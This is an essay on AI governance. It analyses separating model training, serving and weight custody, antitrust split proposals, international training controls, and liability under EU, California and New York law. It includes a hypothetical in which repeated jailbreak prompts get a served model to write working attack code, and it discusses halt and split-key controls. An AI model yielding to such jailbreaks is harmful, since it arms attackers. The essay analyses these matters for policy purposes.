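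Large investors usually pay a custodian a small fraction of 1% of their assets each year. Brokers also lose a cheap source of funding because they cannot freely use customers' money in their own business.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had no effective separation from Alameda Research, a trading firm mostly owned by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX told customers in its terms of service that they owned their digital assets and that it would not lend them out. But customers sent deposits to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, and FTX's software let Alameda run a negative balance that would have triggered the sale of any other customer's positions. Alameda spent the money on trades, loans and investments.

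When FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. John Ray, who took over as chief executive to manage the bankruptcy, reported that the company did not have a complete list of its bank accounts. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The bankruptcy estate later recovered enough to repay most customers the dollar value of their accounts on the day FTX collapsed. This owed a good deal to luck, including a rise in the value of FTX's stake in Anthropic. Customers who had held bitcoin missed the later rise in its price.

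FTX also provides an unusually good comparison, because some of its subsidiaries followed separation rules but had the same owner and faced the same crisis as its main exchange. Federal rules required LedgerX, an American derivatives exchange that FTX had bought in 2021, to keep customers' property separate. After FTX collapsed, the head of LedgerX's regulator told Congress that this property was safe. Japanese law also required FTX's Japanese exchange to keep customers' assets separate, and its customers could withdraw them again from February 2023.

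The comparison is imperfect because the two subsidiaries were small, and Bankman-Fried might have tried harder to get at their assets if they had held billions. Regulators also supervised them more closely in other ways. But the difference fits how the rules are supposed to work, and it appeared within months.

Rules that separate accounts give less protection when one firm still controls all of them. The American broker MF Global had to keep customers' money in segregated accounts, but its own staff could move it. As the firm ran out of cash in October 2011, they transferred customers' money to cover its needs, leaving the customers' accounts about $1.6 billion short. The customers got their money back after a long wait.

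An outside record also helps only if somebody checks it. Bernard Madoff's firm claimed to hold the securities it said it was buying for clients. A central depository could have confirmed that they did not exist, but the Securities and Exchange Commission investigated Madoff several times without getting that confirmation. After his arrest in 2008, the commission required many advisers with custody of clients' assets to undergo surprise inspections by independent accountants.

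Even a good custodian protects customers only against theft and misuse, not against losses from an honest manager's bad investments.

### Conditions that recur in the successes

The clearest successes are the separately held assets at LedgerX and FTX Japan. The AEC's early control of the capsules is a weaker success, because it kept the capsules out of military hands but may not have prevented anything. The NRC became a stronger regulator after 1979. In these cases someone had the money and knowledge to do the job, a legal duty to do it, and an object they could inspect.

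| Body or arrangement | Own budget | Own expertise | Legal duty | What it can count or inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC as weapons custodian | Yes | Yes, but the military did most of the work at storage sites | Yes, until the president ordered a transfer | Every weapon and capsule |
| NRC | Yes, now mostly from fees that licence holders pay | Yes, but weak on operators' mistakes before 1979 | Yes | Equipment and records, but not the chance of an accident |
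| Offshore safety bureau | Yes, but under the same department as leasing | Limited at first | Yes, though a secretary's order divided the work | Platforms and equipment, with much of the well under the seabed |
| Ring-fenced bank | Its own capital | Its own board and managers | Yes | Deposits, loans and capital |
| Outside custodian of investors' assets | Yes, from its customers' fees | Yes | Yes | Every security and every dollar |

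A separate budget matters because a custodian that borrows the user's staff soon depends on the user. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had plenty of money but did not spend enough of it on staff at the storage sites. When it proposed in 1966 to give up custody of its last weapons, it argued in part that its few custodians duplicated work the military was already doing.

A custodian needs expertise to be able to disagree with the user. Bradbury's scientists could tell generals that a bomb needed work the armed forces could not do. That argument lost its strength once the military had trained about 1,500 people to inspect and maintain the stockpile. The companies drilling offshore knew far more about deepwater wells than the offshore agency's inspectors did, and breaking up the agency did not change that.

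The legal duty has to include some protection against gradual removal. Civilian custody of nuclear weapons ended through a series of transfers, and no president ever announced its end. Each transfer was made in response to a practical complaint about a particular base, ship or type of bomb, and each made the remaining civilian custody look less useful. A duty that Congress has to repeal in public is harder to weaken gradually than one a president or a secretary can change by letter.

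Outsiders can check a custodian's work without relying on its word when they can count what it holds. If a vault should hold 50 capsules and an inspector finds 49, one is missing. Comparing customers' balances with the bank's records would likewise reveal a missing billion dollars. Nobody can count a reactor's safety, so the NRC could issue licences and collect reports for four years without learning that its inspections were missing important dangers.

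## Should governments split AI developers or take custody of weights?

Congress passed a law to break up the Atomic Energy Commission, and Parliament passed one to ring-fence British banks. Lawmakers could also split AI companies, and several writers have proposed how. Most of them want to reduce market power, the ability of a few large firms to raise prices and shut out rivals. Few propose separating training from serving, or taking custody of weights away from developers, to make AI safer. Proposals for public or international control of AI go further toward moving custody, though some leave out who would hold the weights.

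### Where the proposals draw the line

Structural separation is a legal rule that bars one firm from operating in two specified lines of business. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a 1906 law that stopped American railroads from carrying goods produced by companies in which they had a stake, which kept them from favouring their own freight. The two law professors divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They suggest separating cloud computing from the layers above it, so that cloud companies would sell computing power to everyone on equal terms, much like electricity. They argue that such a rule is easy to enforce because a regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business. A milder rule would let a cloud company keep its own models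 but require it to treat rival developers equally, which a regulator would have to keep checking.

In *After the AI Crash* (Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, 2026), Ramzanali proposes a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 US law that separated commercial from investment banking. Companies that develop AI models, or software that uses AI, could not own data centres, cloud businesses, chip designers or power plants, but could still rent computing power. Google's parent company, Alphabet, would sell Google Cloud and its chip business. Amazon would split into AWS and a retail company, Microsoft would spin off its cloud business, and OpenAI would leave its data centre ventures. Ramzanali is mainly worried about a financial crash. Chip and cloud companies invest in AI developers, which spend the money on chips and cloud services, so trouble at one company could quickly spread to the others.

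The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, lists several possible separations in *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*. One would keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Another would keep developers of those models out of other AI markets.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, August 2026) proposes dividing each company into product innovation and computing operations. The government would run product innovation like a national laboratory and computing operations like a public water or electricity utility.

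| Proposal | Where it draws the line | Main aim | Could one body still train and serve a model? | Who would hold the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narechania and Sitaraman | Between cloud computing and models | Less market power | Yes, on rented machines | Not specified |
| Ramzanali | Between AI software and physical infrastructure | Fewer financial crashes and less market power | Yes, on rented machines | Not specified |
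| AI Now Institute | Several options, including between foundation models and other AI markets | Less market power | Depends on the option | Not specified |
| Schneier and Sanders | Between product innovation and computing operations | Public benefit | Probably not | Not specified |

Existing antitrust law might not be enough to force any of these splits. Two federal judges found that Google had illegal monopolies, one in online search and one in advertising technology, but neither broke up the company, as Hendrix (2026) notes in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*. Splitting up the AI industry would probably require a new law.

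Congress has mostly considered measures that would not split AI developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes bills that would instead require audits, let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, or make developers maintain a way to shut their systems down. In December 2026 Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman from Seattle, proposed separating ownership of AI infrastructure from ownership of AI systems. She confirmed that Amazon would have to give up one or the other, according to Saxena's *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (2026). Her framework would also require federal charters and safety testing. Congress could impose both without splitting companies, so the safety benefit of testing doesn't depend on the separation.

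### What a split would do to the weights

Narechania and Sitaraman place the interfaces customers use to reach a model in the same layer as the model. If the law separated cloud computing from models, OpenAI could still train a model, judge whether it was safe and sell access to it, as long as it rented the machines. This separation would not stop developers from judging the safety of their own models, and would do little to prevent premature release.

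A split that barred AI developers from owning their computing hardware would put their models' weights on another company's machines. Google can now keep the weights of its Gemini models on machines it owns. After a split, another company would own those machines, and its engineers might be able to reach the weights. A developer that wanted an isolated site for its most dangerous models could not own the building or the hardware, so it would have to rely on contracts and on chips that prove which software they are running.

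A split would also remove Google Cloud's conflict of interest in monitoring how customers use a rival's model, because an independent cloud company would have no model of its own to favour. It would still have a commercial reason to monitor customers lightly.

Amazon Bedrock, where AWS runs Claude for customers, is an awkward borderline case for Ramzanali's rule. The rule would let AWS keep its data centres but not develop software that uses AI. If Bedrock counted as such software, AWS might have to hand the serving of Claude back to Anthropic, which would leave training and serving less separate than they are today. AWS could carry on as before if Bedrock counted as cloud computing.

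A law meant to improve safety could bar companies that train frontier models from serving them to the public. It would have to allow the inference needed for reinforcement learning and specify whether the developer's own staff could use the model. If it didn't address staff use, a developer could keep its best model for its own research without violating the ban.

AI Now's option of keeping foundation model developers out of other AI markets could come close to separating training from deployment, if lawmakers counted chatbots and programming tools as other markets. OpenAI would then have to license its models to other companies instead of running ChatGPT. Ramzanali thinks splitting models from applications may be too difficult at present, because products that model developers build themselves, such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, are central to innovation in the industry.

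### The cost of a second profit margin

A standard objection among economists to splitting a company from its supplier is that each will add its own profit margin, and customers will pay for both. Suppose customers buy *Q* units of a model's output when the price is *P* = 100 − *Q*, and training and serving cost nothing. A single company that does both maximizes its profit, *P* × (100 − *P*), by charging 50. It then sells 50 units and earns 2,500.

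Suppose the law splits the company into a trainer and a server, and the trainer charges the server a fee *w* for each unit.

1. The server keeps *P* − *w* on each unit, so it earns (*P* − *w*) × (100 − *P*). Its best price is halfway between the fee and 100, or (100 + *w*)/2.
2. At that price it sells (100 − *w*)/2 units.
3. The trainer can predict this. It earns *w* × (100 − *w*)/2, which is highest when *w* is 50.
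4. The server therefore pays 50 per unit, charges customers 75 and sells 25 units.

The trainer earns 1,250 and the server 625, so their joint profit is 1,875 instead of 2,500. Customers lose proportionally more, because the difference between what the output is worth to them and what they pay falls from 1,250 to 312.5.

The objection is weaker if several companies serve the same model. If each company decides how much to sell while taking the others' sales as given, the trainer's best fee is still 50, but competition reduces the margin the companies add to it.

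| Companies serving the model | Price to customers | Units sold | Joint profit of trainer and servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 25 | 1,875 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 2,344 |
| Very many | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |

More servers also mean more copies of the weights to guard, so the cheapest arrangement for customers is not the safest against theft.

If the trainer charged a flat fee for a licence and nothing per unit, the loss could disappear even with one server, because the server would choose a price of 50, as the undivided company did. The flat fee would also help with monitoring, because a trainer that earned nothing from extra use would have less reason to loosen the filters. That would make the trainer a better choice than the server to set them, though it might still worry that strict filters would reduce what the server would pay for the next licence.

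If prices did rise, customers would lose useful work, but some risks might fall, because there would be fewer requests to monitor and some people who might have misused the model would not pay for it. Misuse would fall by less than total use, however. Raising the price from 50 to 75 drives away customers who value a unit at somewhere between the two, such as a student or a small charity. A criminal who expects to make 90 from it would still pay, and one using a stolen login would not care about the price. Fewer sales would not protect the weights from theft, and lower profits would leave the trainer with less money for security and for its next model.

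### Would a split speed up the race?

People worried about safety have another reason to be wary of breakups. If a split makes it easier for new companies to compete, as its supporters hope, each developer may feel more pressure to release its models early.

Suppose a careful developer is considering delaying a model for three months, and each of its rivals has a 20% chance of launching something comparable in that time. The chance that at least one rival launches first is 36% with two rivals and 67% with five. With more rivals, the developer has more to lose by waiting, even though its own model is no more dangerous.

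Splitting a developer into one company that trains models and another that serves them does not create a second trainer, so extra rivals would have to come from elsewhere. Cloud companies without models of their own would have no reason to keep the best chips from a newcomer. A serving company that depended on one trainer would also want alternatives, and might pay another company to develop them. Narechania and Sitaraman want more competition among the companies that build on cloud computing, so new trainers would be a success by their standard.

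Ramzanali's proposal could also slow development by cutting off some of its funding. Chip and cloud companies now have a reason to subsidise AI developers, because the developers buy their products. Under a split, Nvidia would have to sell its stakes in AI developers, and AWS could not keep Amazon's stake in Anthropic. Developers would have to persuade other investors that a bigger model was worth the cost. This effect looks weaker now than when Ramzanali proposed the split in March 2026, because Anthropic's share sale in November showed that public investors would also fund the company. The split would probably bring in more developers just behind the frontier. The effect on the leaders' speed would depend on whether they lost more money from suppliers than they could raise elsewhere.

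Agreeing to slow down would also be harder with more rivals. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so developers can coordinate on safety. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have questioned whether this would strengthen the largest firms. Their concern is reasonable, because an agreement to delay models could also keep prices high.

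Common rules for releasing models would deal with much of this problem, because a company that waited for test results would not lose customers to one that skipped the tests. Regulators could apply the same tests to ten developers as well as to three, though they would need more inspectors. A government that wants to split the industry would therefore do better to set the release rules first. However, these rules would not bind developers abroad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

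### Are the layers already competitive?

Defenders of the industry reply that there is no monopoly to break up. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), a column on a conservative opinion site, calls AI one of the most competitive sectors in America, with companies racing to design chips and build models and data centres. But it also quotes David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI have "a duopoly on frontier intelligence".

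Concentration varies by layer in Ramzanali's figures. Anthropic had 40% of foundation model revenue, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. In cloud computing, Amazon had 29%, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Estimates put Nvidia's share of AI chips as high as 95%.

American antitrust agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, a market with a total above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The three leading model developers alone contribute 2,770, and Nvidia would contribute about 9,000 in chips. The three leading cloud companies contribute only 1,410. By this measure, the industry's reply fails for chips and models but is more plausible for cloud computing, the layer that most proposals would separate.

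Three companies can take most of a market's revenue and still compete fiercely. Schneier and Sanders argue that the best models perform so similarly that they are basically commodities, and that Chinese and open-source developers give away models only a few months behind them. The market share figures for models come from a 2025 survey of business spending by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, and shares in a young market can change quickly.

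If competition is as intense as the industry says, there is less reason to split companies to lower prices, but each company is also under more pressure to release models early, which could make them less safe. Sacks concludes from the supposed duopoly that Anthropic and OpenAI can slow down without anyone's permission. Each can slow work on its own models, but Google and the Chinese developers could use the time to catch up.

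### Public ownership

Some politicians would have the government own part of AI companies without splitting them. In June 2026, President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading developers, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% federal stake.

A shareholder does not get a copy of the weights, so neither plan would change custody. Both would give the government a financial interest in selling more AI. A government that owned half of a developer would lose money whenever its regulator delayed a model. The American agency that regulated offshore drilling and collected the revenue from it had a similar conflict of interest. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that Sanders's plan would give the government incentives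 to make sure these companies never fail.

Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders would go further and bring the whole company into public ownership, but only if OpenAI and Anthropic failed in the financial markets. Such a failure does not look imminent after Anthropic's share sale. Of the four structural proposals, theirs comes closest to separating training from serving. A national laboratory overseen by Congress would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run the computing. They also want public bodies to limit the resources spent on training, which would address the race between companies toward ever larger training runs more directly than a market split does.

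Schneier and Sanders do not say who would hold the weights. If every regional utility needed a copy, thieves would have many more places to attack. Schneier and Sanders also want the most important models to become "open". If that meant publishing the weights, a custodian would have nothing left to protect.

### An allied project that holds the weights

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies. It would start with one pilot model. If that went well, the partnership would be the first, and perhaps only, buyer of each new generation of the best chips, until most or all of the largest training runs took place inside it. Companies could still train models outside the partnership, but they would find it hard to get enough chips for a frontier model. They could also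 build products on the partnership's models and use its older chips.

The computers would be in the United States, and its national security agencies would run their physical, personnel and computer security. Belfield gives two options for the finished weights:

- The partnership keeps them, and users in all the member countries send requests over the internet.
- The partnership transfers copies to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which can adapt the model and serve it to local users.

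The first option keeps the weights with one custodian, which also trains and serves the model. The second separates the main training run from serving, but creates more copies and lets their holders change them. Inspectors would have to make sure nobody passed on a copy or trained dangerous abilities into it. Belfield compares this arrangement to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under international supervision. The comparison is weaker for theft, because copying a file, unlike stealing uranium, leaves the original untouched.

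Belfield ranks a national project, an allied partnership and private companies on several criteria. The national project comes first for security and private companies come last. The partnership comes first for safety, partly because a clear lead over rivals would reduce the pressure to cut corners. These rankings are Belfield's own judgement, offered as a contribution to an open debate. They also depend on frontier AI continuing to need enormous computing clusters, which governments can find and control.

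Companies might resist adopting government security standards on their own. Staff might need background checks and permission to travel, and might have to work in windowless offices where personal phones are not allowed. Belfield expects this to slow research and make hiring harder, so a developer is unlikely to adopt the standards unless its competitors must do the same. This is a good argument for a government requirement, but the government could impose one without holding the weights.

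### An agreement that controls training

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would stop the largest training runs altogether. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with today's methods. The agreement would measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

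| Size of a new training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions such as safety tests or medical technology |

The upper limit is slightly below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a model it released in late 2024. For runs in the middle band, a developer would have to give checkpoints, including the final model, to an international technical body on request. The technical body would therefore become a second custodian, though the developer would keep its own copy. The body could also order a run to pause. The inspectors could not take data or storage devices away from the site.

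The draft would leave data centres in private hands, and inspectors would check that owners used their chips to run existing models and not to train forbidden ones. One way to enforce this is to connect the chips with slow cables. Large-scale training requires chips to exchange far more data than serving does, so a data centre with slow connections could serve models but not train them at scale. This would separate serving from training more firmly than a rule about who owns the building. Slow cables would be less reliable at preventing reinforcement learning, because much of it is inference.

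The articles on training, chips and research do not assign custody of existing models. Developers could keep running these models but could do only limited further training on them. The technical body might therefore hold copies of medium-sized new models while the most capable older ones stayed with the companies that trained them. Scher and colleagues accepted this because, as of August 2025, existing models did not seem able to do much dangerous research. They also wrote that once a model could cause catastrophic harm just by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training. After the break-ins of 2026, a new version of the agreement would need to cover the weights of existing models.

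A plan by Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further on existing systems. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Cabinet-level agency had set safety rules. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a column opposed to the plan, says the agency would also supervise the destruction of prohibited systems. The agency could do this without taking custody of the weights, but it could not rule out a hidden copy.

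### Would a government custodian have too much power?

Any public custodian strong enough to restrain a developer could also misuse its power. The Blaze column warns that politicians could influence which models the new agency allows. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership in the name of safety. Belfield concedes that the allied partnership would concentrate power, reducing frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, and would need strong oversight by Congress and the courts.

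Scher and colleagues reply that power is already becoming concentrated among very few people. If a private company built a superintelligence that it could control, they expect between one and ten people would decide what to do with it. They think their agreement carries less risk of authoritarian rule because it would prevent anyone from building such a system. This argument defends their plan better than it defends Belfield's, since the partnership would keep training more powerful models and the American government would probably make the final decisions.

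The danger also depends on what the custodian can do with the weights. The June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that the United States can get a model withdrawn without holding a copy. A complete, usable copy would let officials remove a model's safeguards and run it themselves, perhaps for surveillance or cyberattacks, without any company employee noticing.

If a government instead held one share of a split key and the developer held the other, officials could block a transfer but could not run the model alone. They might still order the developer to hand over its share, so it would be safer to give a third share to a court or an allied government that they could not command. Belfield describes a similar control for training, in which chips start work only after every party has cryptographically approved the job.

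Each additional veto makes secret misuse harder and deadlock more likely. Under the MIRI draft, either the American or the Chinese inspectors could stop a training run for political reasons. Belfield expects the United States to avoid that problem in the allied partnership by consulting the other members and keeping the final decision for itself. The allies could object or leave, but they could not take the model with them if the weights were on American soil.

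## Who is responsible for harm when the functions are split?

If one company trains and deploys a model and stores its weights, victims and regulators know whom to pursue when something goes wrong. If these functions are split between companies, each can blame another. The European Union places most duties on the company that puts a model on the market, while California and New York place them on the company that trained it. None of the three has a category for a company that only stores weights.

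### Providers and deployers in the EU

The AI Act's two main roles are provider and deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider develops a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system in its work, as a bank does when it answers customers with a chatbot. A cloud company that runs a model for the bank is therefore not necessarily a deployer, although it does much of what engineers call deployment.

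The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act cover several cases in which these functions are split between companies. If company B trains a model for company A, and A puts it on the market, A is the provider. A firm that only trains models on contract would therefore not have the provider's duties. A firm that licenses its own model to a company that serves it in the EU would have those duties, because it was the first to make the model available there.

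Responsibility can shift if the trainer hands over the model outside the EU and the other company builds it into a product for European customers. The trainer is still the provider unless it has clearly ruled out use in the EU. If it has, the other company becomes the provider and is responsible for a model it may not be able to fix.

Under the guidelines, an online repository does not become the provider of a model that someone uploads to it. This is the guidelines' closest example to a company that only serves models. A cloud company that serves a model under the trainer's name is probably in the same position, though running a model involves more than offering a download. The cloud company would become a provider if it changed the model enough, which the Commission roughly defines as using more than a third of the computing that went into the original training. Ordinary fine-tuning would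 use far less.

The Commission treats control over the weights as an important factor when it is unclear who changed a model. This makes sense when a customer fine-tunes a model through the trainer's interface and never holds a copy. The test would work less well with a separate custodian, because the company that controls the weights would not be the one that chose the change.

A company that only stores weights has no role of its own under the EU AI Act. The Act classes the most capable models as models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of such a model must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. If a custodian guarded the weights, the provider would still owe that duty and would have to bind the custodian to it by contract. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that fall short. The Commission's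 guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A split can also change who supervises a developer's AI. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) describes amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. They give the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising an AI system and its underlying model when both come from the same provider or from related ones. A European Parliament summary notes exceptions, such as sectors with their own supervisors. A developer that divides itself into subsidiaries would therefore usually keep one supervisor. If it split into unrelated firms, a national authority could supervise the AI system while the AI Office supervised the model.

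### Frontier developers in California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that the New York law does not cover companies that only use, deploy, license or host other firms' models. SB 53's wording leads to the same result in California.

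| Company | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Only trains | Provider if it makes the model available in the EU, but not if it trains for another firm that does so | Covered above 10²⁶ operations |
| Only serves | Probably not the model's provider, unless the model was made for it or it changes the model heavily | Not covered |
| Only stores weights | No role of its own | Not covered |

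Both states define deployment as making a model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving a copy to an independent serving company would count as deployment, so the trainer would have to publish its report on the model by the time it handed over the copy, even if the public could not use the model for months. Giving a copy to an outside evaluator would not count. Neither law specifies whether a sister company is a third party.

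The laws define catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and they require large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. But a separate custodian is not a developer, so it has no duty to report a theft. Suppose a custodian discovers on 1 March that thieves copied the weights and used them in an attack that injured people, but tells the trainer only on 20 March. New York's 72-hour deadline would start when the trainer learned enough to believe that an incident had occurred, so a report on 23 March would be on time. California allows 15 days from the trainer's discovery, so its deadline would be 4 April. If the theft had injured nobody, the trainer might not have to report it.

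Employees can also lose some whistleblower protection. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing staff who work on these risks and report a serious danger. If those staff moved to an independent custodian, that rule would not bind their new employer, though California's general whistleblower law would still apply.

The heaviest duties, and all the fines for breaking the reporting and safety framework rules, fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Both states count the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control), so a developer cannot avoid these rules by moving its sales to a subsidiary. Full separation could still put a trainer below the threshold. If an independent trainer earned $400 million a year in licence fees and the serving company earned $10 billion from customers, neither would be a large frontier developer. A trainer at the frontier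 would probably need more revenue than that, but a new one funded by investors might not.

### Two OpenAI companies and one model

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 shows how a corporate group can assign legal duties to different companies without splitting the work between them. Under the framework, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited is the EU provider. The Irish company does not need to train any models, because a provider can have someone else develop its model.

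According to OpenAI, material changes to the framework go to both the Irish company's board and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The framework describes one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents, with no separate versions for the Irish company. It does not mention any power for the Irish board to make researchers elsewhere in the group retrain a model.

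This matters little as long as the group's managers want both companies to comply, because they can tell the researchers to fix whatever the Irish company is responsible for. If the two companies had different owners, the Irish one might be unable to meet its duties to the European Commission without the other's help. It would need a contractual right to that help, and enough money to pay for any harm in the meantime.

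### When a company cannot pay for the harm

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders. Suppose a subsidiary has $1 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But shareholders normally lose no more than they have put into a company, so the subsidiary's owners can lose at most $1 billion, and their expected loss is only $10 million.

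Suppose a safeguard costing $50 million would halve the chance of an accident. It would prevent $500 million in expected harm but reduce the owners' expected losses by only $5 million, so they have no financial reason to buy it. If the parent company had another $50 billion in assets and did the same work itself, the safeguard would reduce its expected losses by $255 million. Moving a dangerous activity into a thinly funded subsidiary can therefore make the activity less safe, even if the same engineers do the work in the same building.

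| What the owners can lose | What the safeguard saves them | Worth $50 million to them? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million | No |
| $10 billion | $50 million | They break even |
| $51 billion | $255 million | Yes |
| $100 billion | $500 million | Yes |

The most direct remedy is to make the parent liable for its subsidiary's harm, which moves the owners from the top row to the third. Courts seldom do this without a statute, so a legislature would have to write the rule. But a parent that must pay for a subsidiary's mistakes will want to control it, and a custodian was supposed to be free of that control. Parent liability also would not cover a custodian that has no parent.

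A minimum capital rule would require the company itself to have more to lose. In this example, $10 billion is enough to make the owners indifferent, so the rule need not demand the full $100 billion. The capital would have to be in assets that keep their value after an accident. Model weights would be unsuitable because they could lose most of their value as soon as a regulator withdrew the model. A high requirement would keep out small specialist firms, which are otherwise among the more plausible independent custodians.

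Compulsory insurance needs less money up front. If an insurer covered the first $20 billion of harm, the premium would have to be at least $200 million to cover the 1% risk. The safeguard would cut that minimum to $100 million, so it would pay for itself if the insurer could check that it worked and lowered the premium to match. With little past data, insurers might charge careful and careless firms the same. But they would have a reason, which shareholders lack, to inspect the custodian's security.

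Under joint liability, victims can collect the whole amount from any company that shares responsibility. Suppose a trainer has $30 billion, a server $60 billion and a custodian $1 billion, and a court holds them equally responsible for $100 billion in harm. If each owes only its own third, the trainer and the custodian run out of money and victims receive about $64 billion. Under joint liability, victims can take the rest of the server's assets too, for a total of $91 billion. The server would then have good reason to check the custodian's security before hiring it. It might also refuse to work with a small custodian, or insist on running the custodian's security itself.

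State AI laws supply none of these remedies. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and New York caps them at $3 million for repeat violations. Both amounts are negligible beside a harm of $100 billion. Victims cannot sue under New York's act, though they keep any claims they have under other laws. The act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. Courts would have to divide the blame, probably years after the event. Until then, an order to stop is more useful than a fine because it works even against a company with no money.

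### Can a duty fall between two companies?

Money does not solve the problem when no group thinks a task is its own. Suppose one group builds a model, another tests it and a third secures it. If the model turns out to discriminate, the testers can say that they did not build it, and the builders can say that finding such faults was the testers' job. General risk frameworks do not prevent this. For example, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. Each of these involves all three groups, so every group can follow the framework in its own area while nobody takes responsibility for some risks.

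Suppose a serving company notices a few dozen accounts sending variations of one jailbreak prompt, which gets the model to write working attack code. The company can ban the accounts and add a filter, but the weakness is in the weights, and other companies serve the same model. Only the trainer can correct it, and the trainer has not seen the prompts. The custodian sees nothing unusual because nobody has copied or moved the weights.

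In California and New York, nobody would have to report this. The company serving the model is not a frontier developer, and the trainer must report only certain incidents, most of them only if harm has already occurred. In the EU, the trainer would normally be the provider and would have to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout the model's life. But the evidence is on the serving company's machines. The provider must send documentation to companies that build on its model, and the Commission's FAQ doesn't describe any duty for the serving company to send warnings back.

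The argument holds for this case, but it shows only that the warning could get lost. Amazon told Anthropic about the Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026 without any such rule, and AWS now reviews Claude traffic itself. Warnings get lost inside single companies too, as when OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI is responsible for what all its employees failed to do, whereas when a warning gets lost between two companies, each may have met its own legal duties.

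### What the three companies would have to agree

The companies could close such gaps by listing every risk management task and signing an agreement that assigns each one to a company. This requires a lot of trust, since rivals may have to show each other sensitive material. Four subjects matter most in an agreement between the companies that train the model, deploy it and hold its weights.

The contract should set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than the law does, and the deadline should run from when an incident is first suspected. If the server and the custodian had to warn the trainer within 12 hours, the trainer could investigate and still meet New York's 72-hour limit. Both states require the trainer to alert the authorities within 24 hours of discovering an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the server and the custodian should warn the trainer of such risks immediately.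 The custodian should also report any unexplained access to the weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

A patch deadline for the trainer alone covers only part of the delay. Suppose the server takes three days to recognise an attack and one to report it, the trainer ten to retrain and test the model, the custodian one to release the new version, and the server five to install it. Customers are exposed for 20 days, and the trainer accounts for half of them. Each step needs its own time limit, and the server needs a temporary measure, such as a filter or a switch to an older model. California and New York also require a new public report when a patch substantially modifies the model, and the trainer should prepare it while testing the fix.

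**Authority to halt.** The trainer, the deployer and the custodian should each be able to stop the model alone, but restarting it should require the others' agreement. The deployer can shut down its machines, the custodian can refuse to renew the key, and the trainer can withdraw its approval. The contract also has to say who pays for a false alarm. If a halt cost the deployer $5 million a day and the custodian had to cover the loss, a custodian earning $50 million a year would lose a year's income in ten days, so it would almost never use its power. Protecting anyone who halts in good faith from liability for the loss would fix that, though the deployer would want a quick outside review so that a mistaken halt did not last for weeks.

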